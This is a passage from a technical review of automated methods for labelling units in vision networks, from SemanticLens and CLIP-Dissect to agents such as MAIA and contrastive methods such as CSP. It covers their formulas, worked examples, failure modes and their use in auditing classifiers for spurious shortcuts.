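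### SemanticLens: one vector per unit

SemanticLens, the method that Dreyer and colleagues used on the melanoma network, is designed to remove irrelevant parts of an image before CLIP processes it. For each of the images that activate a unit most, usually 30, it uses Concept Relevance Propagation to trace the activation back through the network and score each pixel's contribution. It then crops the image to exclude parts that score less than 1% of the maximum. If a unit responds to wheels, the crop should remove most of the car and the street.

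An image–text model $F$ turns each crop into a vector, and the average of these vectors represents the unit. If $E_k$ is the set of crops for unit $k$, the unit's vector is

$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|E_k|} \sum_{x \in E_k} F(x)$$

Averaging should cancel backgrounds that vary from crop to crop, but not something that appears in most of them. It also produces one vector even when the crops show unrelated things. If half of them show snow and half show dogs, the average lies between the two, and the closest text might be "sled dog", which would describe neither group. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* avoids this by clustering a unit's high-activation patches and labelling each cluster separately.

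To choose a label, SemanticLens computes the cosine similarity between the unit's vector and each concept in the vocabulary. The text encoder receives the concept inside short templates, such as "an image of a close-up of" followed by the concept. The templates have some similarity to any picture, so the program subtracts the unit's similarity to an empty template:

$$\text{score}(t, k) = \cos(F(t), \vartheta_k) - \cos(F(\text{empty}), \vartheta_k)$$

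Suppose a unit's best match is "palm tree", with a similarity of 0.27, and the empty template has a similarity of 0.22. The unit's score is the difference, 0.05. Another unit whose best match is "wheel", with a similarity of 0.23, would score only 0.01 if its empty template also had 0.22. In one analysis, Dreyer and colleagues required a score of at least 0.025, which would leave the second unit unlabelled. The subtraction affects whether a unit gets a label and makes scores easier to compare when an auditor searches all units for one concept. It doesn't change which concept ranks first for a unit, because it lowers every concept's score by the same amount.

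An unlabelled unit can still be important. Dreyer and colleagues manually inspected unlabelled units that mattered for the class "ox" and found one that responded to palm trees and another that responded to watermarks.

Dreyer and colleagues also compared SemanticLens with CLIP-Dissect and INVERT on 200 units from each of five ImageNet classifiers. They generated 40 synthetic images for every concept and scored each label by how strongly its images activated the unit compared with images of other concepts. With a vocabulary rich in object parts, SemanticLens came first on four of the five networks, probably because of cropping. With Broden's concepts, CLIP-Dissect beat it on all five. The gap was widest on three older VGG networks, whose units tend to be harder to interpret. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a plain average becomes noisy for such units and that a weighting like SoftWPMI's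 could help.

### Linear Explanations: the whole activation range

CLIP-Dissect and SemanticLens both discard nearly all the probe images. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a unit's influence this leaves out. They set one unit of a ResNet-50 to zero at a time and recorded the change in accuracy and loss on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. On average, the 15 top-activating images accounted for 0.26% of a unit's total effect, the top 100 for 1.5%, and the top tenth for 31%.

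The top 100 images make up 0.2% of the dataset but account for 1.5% of the unit's effect, so each has between seven and eight times the average effect. A description of these images alone still gives little information about the other 98.5%.

Linear Explanations therefore describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts and uses the sum to predict the unit's activation on any image:

$$s(x) = w_1\, p(c_1 \mid x) + w_2\, p(c_2 \mid x) + \dots$$

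The probabilities can come from human annotations or from SigLIP, an image–text model similar to CLIP. SigLIP is suitable because it scores each concept separately, so it can give both "dog" and "snow" a probability close to 1 for a picture of a dog in the snow. In CLIP-Dissect, an image's probabilities add up to 1, so a higher probability for one concept leaves less for the others. Oikarinen and Weng adjusted SigLIP's outputs on ImageNet images with known classes so that they would resemble human judgments of whether a concept is present.

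The program finds the weights in two stages. It first fits all the concepts at once, choosing the weights that minimise the squared difference between predicted and actual activations, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. It then builds a short list from the concepts with the largest weights. At each step it tries ten candidates and adds the one that most improves the prediction. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if no candidate raises the correlation on held-out images by at least 0.02. For the last layer before the ResNet-50's output, the lists averaged 4.7 concepts.

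One of these units activates most strongly on snowmobiles, skis and sleds, and less strongly on dogs and similar animals. Methods that use only the top-activating images gave descriptions of snow that left out the dogs. An auditor relying on those descriptions could mistake a unit that ties snow to certain breeds of dog for an ordinary snow unit.

To test the explanations, Oikarinen and Weng used a different SigLIP model to predict activations on images not used in the fitting. The average correlation with the real activations was 0.38 for Linear Explanations, 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.12 for Network Dissection. When a model from the CLIP family made the predictions, Linear Explanations had a smaller lead over CLIP-Dissect (0.30 against 0.17).

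A harder test replaced the unit's real activations with the predicted ones and checked how well this preserved the network's loss on each image. Linear Explanations scored only 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect only 0.02, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the unit's mean. Oikarinen and Weng think many units have no simple explanation, although better image–text models might help.

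Linear Explanations takes about 4 seconds per unit, after half an hour of preparation for each probe dataset. A layer of 2,048 units would take over two hours, so an auditor might label every unit with CLIP-Dissect, then use Linear Explanations for those that look suspicious or have low scores.

### What each method overlooks

| Method | Images it uses | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | The 100 top-activating images, uncropped | A label for the scene or a broad category instead of the detail |
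| SemanticLens | About 30 top-activating images, cropped | One label for a mixture of concepts, or for something that often appears nearby |
| Linear Explanations | All probe images, uncropped | A missing concept if it appears in too few images |

CLIP-Dissect guards against overly broad labels mainly by correcting for common words. In the label tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, wrongly adding a concept to random images noticeably lowered the WPMI score for only 59% of units, and this result depended on the settings. Correlation, which uses every image, fell noticeably for more than 99% of units.

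Fitting all images can instead miss a rare concept. Suppose a unit responds to a watermark that appears in only five probe images. Adding "watermark" to the explanation may improve the overall correlation by less than 0.02, and the program would then leave it out. Those five images would be at the top of the unit's list, so CLIP-Dissect, SemanticLens or a person could still find the watermark. Since spurious concepts are often rare in the probe dataset, an auditor should not rely on Linear Explanations alone.

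*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend et al., 2026) compared all three methods on the same units, 200 from each of two convolutional networks and two sparse autoencoders (separate networks that rebuild a layer's activations from a few active parts). Each method assigned one label per unit from the same vocabulary. Linear Explanations again gave the best correlation with activations on real images, at 0.28 against 0.24 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.23 for SemanticLens. Its lead was much smaller than in the earlier study, which suggests that much of its advantage comes from combining several concepts.

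The order changed on images generated from the labels, where the units reached on average 38% of their maximum activation with CLIP-Dissect's labels, 37% with those of Linear Explanations and 36% with SemanticLens's. These differences are small, but CLIP-Dissect was ahead of SemanticLens for all four sources.

The ranking was different on skin images. In a test on 64 sparse autoencoder features from a dermatology model, where the vocabulary contained only the eight diagnoses, CLIP-Dissect had the highest correlation of the three methods (0.21) and Linear Explanations the lowest (0.14). Bouanani and colleagues attribute this to the settings of Linear Explanations and the small number of images that activated each feature. A method that works best on everyday photographs may therefore be a poor choice for a medical audit.

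All three methods take a higher activation as a sign that more of the concept is present. In *MICLIP*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that activation can be a poor guide to a unit's role, since even a negative activation can support a class. They also criticise CLIP-Dissect for relying on a hand-designed similarity measure. They instead train a linear map from a layer's activations into CLIP's vector space, so that the output lies close to both the input image and the name of the class the network predicted. To label a unit, they apply the map to a vector in which only that unit is active and find the nearest text. The label therefore reflects the network's predictions, including wrong ones, as well as its inputs. If a network often mistakes palm trees for oxen, a palm-tree unit could come out closer to "ox", which would tell an auditor something about the unit's role but could hide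 the fact that it responds to palm trees.

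## Labels written by captioning and language models

A method that chooses labels from a list can't be more precise than the list. A program that writes its own text could label Mu and Andreas's rail unit "vertical rails", even though Broden has no such label. Some of these programs only describe the images that activate a unit most. Others also generate new images and check whether the unit responds to them as expected from the description.

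### MILAN: a captioner that learned from human descriptions

Hernandez and colleagues trained a program called MILAN on their 60,000 human descriptions. For each new unit, MILAN takes the 15 images that activate the unit most and highlights the regions where the activation is in the unit's top 1%.

MILAN combines two models. The first is an image captioner that takes all 15 regions at once, rather than the usual single picture, and describes what they have in common. It estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would give the description $d$ to the set of regions $E$. The second is a small language model trained only on the text of the human descriptions. It estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would use $d$ regardless of the unit. MILAN then computes the WPMI score, which CLIP-Dissect also uses, as $\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$.

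There are too many possible texts to score, so the program first uses beam search to collect 50 descriptions to which the captioner assigns high probability. It then picks the one with the highest score.

An invented example shows why the subtraction favours specific descriptions. Suppose a unit responds to dog snouts. The captioner gives "animals" a probability of 0.020 and "dog snouts" 0.012, so on its own it would choose "animals". But people use "animals" for many units, so its general probability is 0.05, while that of "dog snouts" is only 0.0001. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the value used in MILAN, the scores are

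- "animals": log 0.020 − 0.2 × log 0.05 = −3.3
- "dog snouts": log 0.012 − 0.2 × log 0.0001 = −2.6

"Dog snouts" gets the highest score. It is 500 times rarer than "animals", but a $\lambda$ of 0.2 reduces this advantage to a factor of about 3.5 (the fifth root of 500). With $\lambda = 1$, the full factor of 500 would count, and a rare phrase could score highest even if it fitted the regions badly. Hernandez and colleagues also chose a small value because the full subtraction penalises common words such as "the", which led to clumsy text.

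Each test of MILAN left one network's units out of the training data and compared MILAN's labels for those units with the human descriptions, using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. On a ResNet trained on ImageNet, MILAN scored 0.35, the captioner without the subtraction 0.27, and Network Dissection 0.25. On a ResNet trained on scenes, the subtraction raised the score only from 0.30 to 0.31.

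These scores are weak evidence that the labels are correct. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, compared labels from several methods against the same human descriptions and found that labelling every unit "depictions" would have scored higher than all of them. They suspect that the annotators disagreed so much that a generic word was the safest answer. Hernandez and colleagues present their own comparison mainly as a sanity check.

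### How MILAN's labels fail

Hernandez and colleagues show three kinds of failure, with one unit for each.

| Failure | Human description | MILAN's label |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong concept | "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects" | "noodle dishes" |
| Vague description | "sea life" | "similar color patterns" |
| Context described in place of the region | "the crowd" | "athletes" |

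One labelling failure occurred when the captioner mistook brass instruments for noodles. Another can occur when the training descriptions don't cover a concept. In a third, the highlighted regions showed spectators, but the label described the sport around them.

The third kind is probably the most harmful in an audit for shortcuts, because spurious concepts are often in the background. If a unit responds to spectators and supports the class "basketball", an auditor should flag it, but the label "athletes" would make it look legitimate. Vague labels make units hard to find, since a search for "sea" or "fish" would miss a unit labelled "similar color patterns".

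Free-text labels are harder to search because the same concept can appear under many names. Hernandez and colleagues wanted to know whether networks still develop face units when all the faces in their training images are blurred. They searched MILAN's labels for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth", then inspected the matching units by hand to remove any that did not respond to faces. They found 142 face units in networks trained on blurred images and 213 in ordinary ones. The true numbers may be higher, because the search missed any face unit whose label contained none of the five words.

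### Describe-and-Dissect: captions, a summary and a test

Bai and colleagues argue that MILAN becomes unreliable on units unlike those in its small training set. Their method, Describe-and-Dissect, combines existing models in three steps, without any training.

1. The program cuts out the parts of the top-activating images where the unit is most active and adds these crops to the probe dataset. It then selects the images with the highest average activation from the enlarged set, so a unit's top images can include both whole pictures and details.
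2. BLIP, a general-purpose captioner, describes each of these images separately. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, reads the captions and writes five candidate labels that summarise what most of them have in common.
3. Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, produces ten images for each candidate. The program shows all 50 to the network and ranks them by the unit's activation.

To choose a label, the program averages the squared ranks of each candidate's five best images and puts the candidates in order, with the lowest average first. It then multiplies two numbers:

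$$\text{score} = (N - \text{place}) \times \text{similarity}$$

Here $N$ is the number of candidates, and the similarity is CLIP's average cosine similarity between the candidate's generated images and the unit's original top images. Suppose the first-place candidate has a similarity of 0.60 and the second-place candidate 0.85. Their scores are 4 × 0.60 = 2.40 and 3 × 0.85 = 2.55, so the second candidate becomes the label. Including the similarity should help avoid labels whose generated images activate the unit but look little like the real images that activate it.

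The third step is meant to separate what the unit responds to from what accompanies it in the probe images. If all the top images show a red bus in a street, the captions can't show whether the unit responds to the bus or the street, but generated pictures of streets without buses might. Bai and colleagues asked people to rate the labels, and the average was 3.84 out of 5 without this step and 3.97 with it. However, the raters judged how well each label fitted the top-activating images. A label that names the street would fit those images even if the unit responded only to the bus, so the ratings could easily understate the benefit.

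In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) argue that crops are often hard to recognise and lead the captioner to give broad descriptions, such as "various perched creatures". But in their own comparison, labels from Describe-and-Dissect, which uses crops, matched activations on real images better than LINE's did for both networks trained on scenes. Crops may therefore make labels somewhat less precise without making them useless.

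"Fishing" was the most common concept in the labels for one layer of a satellite image classifier, covering 42% of the layer's units, although the classifier's task was to recognise types of land cover such as forest and pasture. The probe dataset also contained everyday photographs from ImageNet and Broden, so the labels may describe photographs that happened to activate the units rather than anything the units respond to in satellite images.

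### MAIA: an agent that designs its own experiments

Describe-and-Dissect tests its candidates once and then stops, even if none of them fits well. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, present MAIA, which can continue testing. The team included several of MILAN's developers, who now considered labelling methods such as their own useful mainly for generating hypotheses. MAIA is an agent, meaning a language model that chooses its next step on the basis of earlier results. It runs on GPT-4V, a model that reads both text and images, and carries out experiments by writing short Python programs. These programs can call several tools:

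- one finds the 15 ImageNet validation images that activate the unit most and highlights the active regions;
- one generates an image from a text;
- one edits an image according to an instruction;
- one records the unit's activation on any image;
- others ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V to describe images or summarise what they share.

The fresh copy has no access to MAIA's hypotheses, so they can't influence its description.

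MAIA usually starts with the images that activate a unit most. It lists several hypotheses about what they have in common, then writes a program to test them. If the unit appears to respond to bow ties, MAIA can generate images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child to see whether the wearer matters. It can also replace the bow tie in a picture with a plain shirt. If the activation stays high, the bow tie was not the cause. MAIA revises its hypotheses based on the activations and runs more tests until it is confident. It then writes a description and a short label, or several labels if the unit responds to unrelated things.

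On units from three networks, MAIA's labels predicted activations better than MILAN's on average, and often about as well as labels from human experts who used the same tools. The result was similar for artificial units whose correct labels were known.

Rott Shaham and colleagues nevertheless conclude that MAIA needs human steering. It sometimes draws conclusions from very few images, and it is prone to confirmation bias. In one case, MAIA generated an underwater picture that activated a unit more than any of the real images, then gave the unit an overly specific label based on that picture without further tests. This may be encouraged by MAIA's instruction to update its hypotheses only when activations are higher than in earlier experiments. That rule gives low activations, which could disprove a hypothesis, less weight than new highs.

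MAIA's tools also make mistakes. The editing model struggles with unusual changes, such as replacing a person with a vase, and the image generator may attach a colour or pattern to the wrong object. If MAIA requests a dog without a leash and the leash remains, it could wrongly conclude that the leash doesn't affect the neuron. MAIA's instructions call for replacements instead of removals because the editing model handles replacements better. Switching to a stronger image generator, DALL-E 3, improved the labels overall, so some of MAIA's errors came from its tools rather than its reasoning.

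### Later agents

Several later projects build on MAIA. OpenMAIA (2025), mentioned by Zaigrajew and colleagues, uses open-source models. *AnyBottle* (2026) adapts MAIA's instructions for smaller models that run locally. Its agent must conclude after 25 rounds and rate its confidence from 0 to 100, with a short reason. An auditor could use these ratings to decide which labels to check first, though a language model can give a wrong label a high rating.

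*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of stopping too early. Its agent, SAIA, investigates a model's score for a whole class instead of a single unit. It first experiments much as MAIA does. When it reaches a conclusion, a separate language model writes prompts for two sets of test images. Both sets show the class, but only one has the feature that supposedly raises the score. If the two average scores are too close, the agent must examine the images that contradicted its conclusion and start another round of experiments.

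In one run, SAIA concluded that a model recognised teddy bears more readily in educational settings. The test images did not support this. Pictures of a child interacting with the bear scored highest, which gave the agent a better hypothesis for the next round. Most runs ended after two to four rounds, and the conclusions generally became more accurate with each round. The agent also found that CLIP's image encoder recognises teachers partly by the classroom behind them, and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

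The same check would suit unit labels. In the underwater case, a second set of images showing similar objects on land could have revealed that the label was too narrow. The check depends on generated images, so it can't correct errors the image generator makes every time.

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* intervenes on a feature inside the vision model and has a language model explain the result. Combining this with the feature's top-activating images produced the best explanations.

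### LINE: a search guided by scores

LINE replaces the agent's free choice of experiments with a fixed loop. Its language model, Llama 3.1 8B, is much smaller than GPT-4V and receives no images. It works only from a scoreboard that lists concepts and the unit's average activation for each.

1. The program shows the network 50 real images from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It puts the five classes with the highest scores on the scoreboard, together with five random ones.
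2. It generates images of these ten concepts and scores them again, so that their scores are comparable with those of later concepts.
3. The language model reads the scoreboard and proposes one new concept of up to three words.
4. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, produces five pictures of the concept with varied lighting and camera angles.
5. The unit's mean activation on the five pictures becomes the concept's score, and the program adds it to the scoreboard.
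6. After ten rounds of steps 3 to 5, the language model proposes a summary of the three best concepts, which the program scores in the same way. The concept with the highest score overall becomes the label.

Zaigrajew and colleagues publish the full record for one unit of a ResNet-50 trained on scenes. On its initial scoreboard, "pool table" scored highest (0.88), followed by "dumbbell" (0.72), "barbell" (0.62) and "parallel bars" (0.35). The other six concepts, including "beer glass" and "chocolate sauce", scored 0.27 or less. The search then continued as follows.

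| Round | Proposed concept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | parallel bars | 0.35 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 4 | bar | 0.10 |
| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 6 | iron | 0.23 |
| 7 | heavy bar | 0.18 |
| 8 | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| 9 | barbell | 0.62 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

One unit received the label "weightlifting", which is not an ImageNet class, so a method limited to ImageNet's class names could not have produced it. Across all the networks tested, the language model supplied the selected label for a quarter of the units.

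The record also shows several weaknesses. Three of the ten rounds repeated concepts from the initial scoreboard, perhaps because the instructions forbid only the language model's own earlier proposals. After round 3, the model proposed only concepts related to weights and bars and never returned to pool tables, even though "pool table" had scored higher than "dumbbell". Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that LINE tends to follow the highest score and neglect a unit's other responses. The summary, "table-based exercise", combined the two themes but described an activity that hardly exists.

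A low score can also have either of two causes. The label "weighted axis" may have scored low because the unit doesn't respond to such objects, or because the image generator didn't know what to draw. Zaigrajew and colleagues point out that a person can find out which by looking at the stored pictures.

An auditor would care more about what in the weightlifting pictures activated the unit. Such pictures probably show people and a gym as well as weights, and the unit responded only half as strongly to dumbbells, so it may be responding to the gym. That would be reasonable in a scene classifier but suspicious in a sports equipment classifier. The search did not include "empty gym" or "weights on a lawn", either of which would have helped determine whether the unit responds to the gym or the weights.

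Scoring concepts by mean activation requires no comparison images, and the score continues to rise after other measures have reached their maximum, which gives the language model a clear direction. But it favours the concept that activates the unit most, not the one that best describes the unit's overall behaviour. For three of the six networks tested, the best concept on the initial scoreboard matched activations on real images better than LINE's final label did, although LINE was slightly ahead on average. The initial scoreboard can also limit the search. LINE failed to find a feature for graduation clothing, which Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute partly to unrelated starting concepts.

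### Describing images or experimenting

An experiment can separate things that always appear together in the probe images. If all of a unit's top images show dogs on grass, MILAN cannot determine whether the unit depends on the dog, the grass or both. MAIA can replace the dog with a lion and measure the new activation. This is especially useful for detecting shortcuts, since a spurious concept by definition occurs together with the class.

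Relying on generated images is a drawback, because a generator draws what the prompt describes and may leave out a faint watermark or a particular style of scale bar. Real top-activating images show exactly what the unit responded to, including marks that nobody would think to put in a prompt. Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA with only real images and with only generated ones, and both versions did worse on average than the full system, which uses both.

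Summarising many captions tends to produce labels that are too broad, such as "various perched creatures", while searching for high activations tends to produce labels that are too narrow, such as the underwater label from MAIA. An auditor who reads "animals" should therefore look for a more specific cause, and one who reads a very specific label from MAIA or LINE should test the neuron on similar images that the label excludes.

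Experiments are also slower. LINE scores up to 21 concepts per unit with five generated pictures each, so it needs up to 105 pictures per unit, or about 215,000 for a layer of 2,048 units. Describe-and-Dissect needs 50 per unit, and MILAN needs none. Generating the pictures takes 88% of LINE's computing time.

Medical images are a harder case because language models and image generators may not know the relevant concepts well enough. Zaigrajew and colleagues list this among LINE's main limitations. But some experiments don't need a generator. An auditor could test whether a unit labelled "scale bar" also responds to hairs by pasting bars onto some skin images, drawing thin dark lines on others, and comparing the activations. Winkler and colleagues added their scale bars digitally in a similar way.

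## When co-occurring objects make the label wrong

A label can be wrong even if the vocabulary contains the right word and the image–text model recognises everything in the pictures. Suppose a unit responds to spider webs, but nearly every web in the probe dataset has a spider in it. "Spider" then fits the unit's top-activating images about as well as "spider web", and a labelling method may choose either.

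### Why the probe images cannot settle the question

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* expresses most labelling methods in one formula. Let $f(x)$ be the unit's activation on image $x$, and let $c(x)$ be the probability that the image shows concept $c$. A method then chooses

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in C} \; \text{sim}(f, c; D)$$

where $C$ is the vocabulary, $D$ is the probe dataset and sim is a measure of fit such as the AUC. The measure depends only on the values of $f$ and $c$ for the images in $D$. If two concepts always appear together, so that $c_1(x) = c_2(x)$ for every image, they get the same score for every unit and under every measure. No method that uses only activations on those images can tell which of the two the unit detects. The same is true of masks if the two concepts also cover the same pixels.

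In practice a labelling program rarely reports a tie, because CLIP gives slightly different scores to two things in the same picture. But that difference doesn't depend on the unit. CLIP may well score a large spider in the middle of a photograph higher than the thin threads around it, even if the unit responds to the threads.

Adding more images of the same kind doesn't help. The paper proves that labelling will probably find the right concept if that concept's true similarity to the unit exceeds every other concept's by at least some gap $\Delta$. For many measures, the probability of an error is at most

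$$|C| \, e^{-\Delta^2 n / 4Q^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of probe images and $Q$ is a constant that depends on the measure. If two concepts always appear together, $\Delta$ is zero and the formula guarantees nothing, however large $n$ is. If they usually appear together, $\Delta$ is small, and halving it means that four times as many images are needed for the same guarantee. Resampling the probe dataset doesn't expose the problem either, since every resample contains the same pairings. A label can therefore be perfectly stable and still name the wrong object.

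Bouanani and colleagues found the spider problem in a real sparse autoencoder feature. Existing methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider", and spiders do appear in almost all its top-activating images. But the image with the fifth-highest activation shows a web without a spider, and pictures generated from the spider labels activated the feature only weakly. The probe dataset contained evidence for the right label in this case, but one picture has little influence on an average over thirty.

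### Two ways to mislead an auditor

A wrong label of this kind can make a legitimate unit look spurious. Bouanani and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to cartons but may be labelled "cat", because cats often sit in cartons. An auditor who finds that a unit labelled "cat" matters for the class "carton" would flag it. If the auditor then disabled the unit, the classifier would lose good evidence for cartons.

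The opposite error, labelling a background unit as the object, hides a shortcut. *DiG-IN* (2023) uses an image generator to change a photograph so that a chosen unit's activation rises or falls. The paper applies this to a unit that earlier researchers had marked as spurious for the class "fiddler crab". Raising the activation added sand to the background, and lowering it removed the sand. Photographs of fiddler crabs often show sand, so many of this unit's top-activating images probably show crabs too. If a labelling method called the unit "fiddler crab", an auditor would see a crab unit supporting the crab class and would not flag it.

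Hiding a shortcut is the more dangerous error, because a flag usually leads to further checks and a harmless-looking label does not. This error is also likely to affect the units an audit is meant to find. If the probe images come from a source similar to the training data, most of the top-activating images for a unit that detects a spurious concept will also show the class object.

### FALCON: removing words that also fit weakly activating images

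One remedy is to look for images that contain one of the two concepts without the other. A contrastive image resembles a unit's top-activating images but activates the unit only weakly. If a picture of a spider without a web barely activates the unit, the unit is probably not responding to the spider.

Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, used such images in a method called FALCON. It first crops the images that activate a unit strongly and uses CLIP to find the five captions that best match each crop, from a collection of 400 million. It then scores every noun, verb and adjective in these captions. For each image, a word gets the similarity of the best-matching caption that contains it, or zero if none does. The word's score is the average of these values over all the images.

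FALCON uses the network's own activations to select contrastive images, on which the unit's activation is below average while the other units in the layer respond much as they do to the top-activating images. The other units' responses count as similar if $h_{-i} \cdot \mu \geq 0.7$, where $h_{-i}$ is the vector of all activations except that of unit $i$, and $\mu$ is its average over the top-activating images. FALCON extracts words from the contrastive images in the same way and deletes them from the unit's list.

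One unit's top-activating images showed komondors, a dog breed with a long corded coat. The highest-scoring words were "white" (0.37), "dog" (0.30), "shaggy" (0.29), "coat" (0.26), "komondor" (0.20) and "corded" (0.16). The contrastive images also showed white dogs, so FALCON deleted "white" and "dog" and kept the other four words. A method that reports only the highest-scoring word would have labelled the unit "white".

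Kalibhat and colleagues showed people the strongly and weakly activating images for 115 units and asked which explanation fitted the first group but not the second. People chose FALCON's words 86.4% of the time, MILAN's description 13.5% and Network Dissection's label 0.1%. This comparison favours FALCON because the question matches its rule for selecting words, and the other two methods did not use the weakly activating images.

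FALCON has two drawbacks for an audit. It could individually label only about a fifth of units, because the rest had too few strongly activating images. It also either keeps a word or deletes it, which Bouanani and colleagues criticise because a concept can be partly relevant. For example, a unit that responds strongly to komondors and weakly to other dogs would lose the word "dog".

### Contrastive Semantic Projection

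Bouanani and colleagues replace the deletion of words with a subtraction of vectors. Their method, Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP), builds on SemanticLens, which averages the CLIP vectors of a unit's top-activating images. For each of these images, CSP finds the most similar image, as measured by CLIP, among those that activate the unit less than its mean. If $p$ is the vector of the top-activating image and $n$ is that of its contrastive image, both of length 1, CSP computes

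$$v = p - \gamma \, (p \cdot n) \, n$$

The product $p \cdot n$ measures how much of $p$ points in the direction of $n$. The subtraction removes all of that part when $\gamma = 1$, which is called full projection, and none of it when $\gamma = 0$. CSP adds up the resulting vectors, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and picks the text whose vector best matches the sum.

A simple model from the paper explains why this can work. It treats an image's vector as a sum of the unit's true concept $c$ and a companion $f$, meaning something that usually appears with it:

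$$p = \alpha c + \beta f$$

The ideal contrastive image shows only the companion, so $n = f$. If $c$ and $f$ have length 1, the subtraction gives

$$v = \alpha c + (1 - \gamma)\beta f - \gamma \alpha (c \cdot f) f$$

The second term is what remains of the companion, and it disappears at $\gamma = 1$. The third term is harmful when the two concepts have something in common ($c \cdot f > 0$), because the subtraction then also removes the part of the true concept that overlaps with the companion.

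For example, let $c$ be the vector for the web and $f$ the vector for the spider, with the invented values $\alpha = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.7$ and $c \cdot f = 0.2$. The example assumes that the texts "spider web" and "spider" have exactly these vectors.

| Strength of subtraction | Match with "spider web" | Match with "spider" |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0$ | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.66 | 0.41 |
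| $\gamma = 1$ | 0.58 | 0 |

Without subtraction, the label would be "spider". Both other settings give "spider web", although the match for "spider web" also falls because of the overlap. CSP also chose "spider web" for the real feature, where the contrastive images showed spiders and insects but no webs.

CSP also can't separate objects that always appear together. If every spider in the probe dataset sat in a web, no image would show the difference. CSP's advantage is in selecting the informative images. A few spiders without webs would hardly change a correlation over 50,000 images, but they could make up most of a contrastive set of thirty.

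Subtracting contrastive images could work well for finding shortcuts. In the horse photograph example, four fifths of the horse pictures had no source tag. For a unit that responds to the tag, the contrastive images would probably be untagged horses, and subtracting them should remove "horse" and leave the tag. But subtraction can leave only what CLIP's vector already contained, so it would still miss a mark too faint for CLIP.

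### How much the labels improve

Bouanani and colleagues tested CSP on the same 200 units per model that they used for the methods without contrastive images. They again generated images from each label and measured the unit's activation on them as a share of its maximum, a measure based on the work of Kopf and colleagues. Full projection averaged 43.3% across the four models and three vocabularies, a relative gain of 6.0% over CLIP-Dissect (40.8%) and 14.0% over SemanticLens (38.0%).

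CSP's gains are modest and depend on the measure. Linear Explanations scored highest in the correlation test on real images, while CSP with the basic vocabulary scored 0.24, about the same as CLIP-Dissect. So CSP seems better at finding a label that activates the unit strongly than at describing the unit's behaviour over its whole range of activations.

An average over 200 units also includes many that were never mislabelled with a co-occurring object, so changes to individual labels may matter more to an auditor. SemanticLens labelled one ResNet-50 unit "resort area", which looks like a background shortcut for almost any class of object. CSP labelled it "thatch palm", a tree that often grows at resorts.

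Contrastive images can also help write the vocabulary. Bouanani and colleagues showed a vision–language model (a language model that also accepts images) nine top-activating images for each of 200 features and asked for three concepts they shared. They then added nine contrastive images and asked for three shared concepts that were absent from those. The number of distinct labels among the 600 answers rose from 390 to 529. Adding the labels from the second request to the basic vocabulary raised activation on generated images by 10.3% on average across the labelling methods, compared with 8.0% for labels from the first.

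### When subtraction removes too much

One feature responded to elephants, and the methods without contrastive images labelled it correctly. CSP with full projection changed the label to "elephant tree", a plant. The contrastive images showed other animals from the same habitat, so the subtraction removed most of what elephants share with them. The best remaining match was a text that contained the word "elephant" but didn't describe an animal. An auditor could easily mistake this label for evidence of a background shortcut. With partial projection ($\gamma = 0.5$), the label was "African elephant".

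Skin images caused a more general failure. On the dermatology features, with only the eight diagnoses as the vocabulary, full projection had a correlation of 0.12 with activations on real images, lower than any of the three methods without contrastive images. Bouanani and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the top-activating and contrastive images, which averaged 0.96. If $p \cdot n = 0.96$, full projection removes over 90% of the vector's squared length, leaving a length of $\sqrt{1 - 0.96^2} = 0.28$. The remainder may be mostly accidental differences between two pictures of skin.

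CSP scored higher with a weaker subtraction ($\gamma = 0.5$) and additional labels written with the help of contrastive images. It reached 0.25, the highest score in the test, ahead of CLIP-Dissect at 0.23. Several methods assigned one feature the label "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the photographs were taken and would deserve a flag in a melanoma classifier. The contrastive images had been taken in the same way, and CSP instead labelled the feature "longitudinal nail streaks", which is a medical sign.

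There is no established rule for choosing $\gamma$. Full projection worked best for the ResNet-50, and $\gamma = 0.9$ worked best for one of the sparse autoencoders. An auditor could run CSP with $\gamma$ at 0.5 and again at 1, then look at the images wherever the labels differ.

Subtraction also goes wrong if the unit needs both concepts, because it removes whatever the two sets of images share. Bouanani and colleagues mention a unit that responds to a cat in a carton. If its contrastive images show cats elsewhere, removing "cat" would leave "carton", although a carton alone might not activate the unit.

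### Testing each candidate on its own

A neuron's top-activating images may suggest several labels, so *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* tests each label on new images.

1. **Select.** The method divides the 99th percentile of a unit's activations by their median and drops the unit if the ratio is below a threshold, usually 10. A low ratio means that the unit has no clear preference. For the remaining units, it keeps the top 20 images.
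2. **Hypothesize.** It crops each image to the most active region, groups similar crops, and uses CLIP to find the two best concepts for each group.
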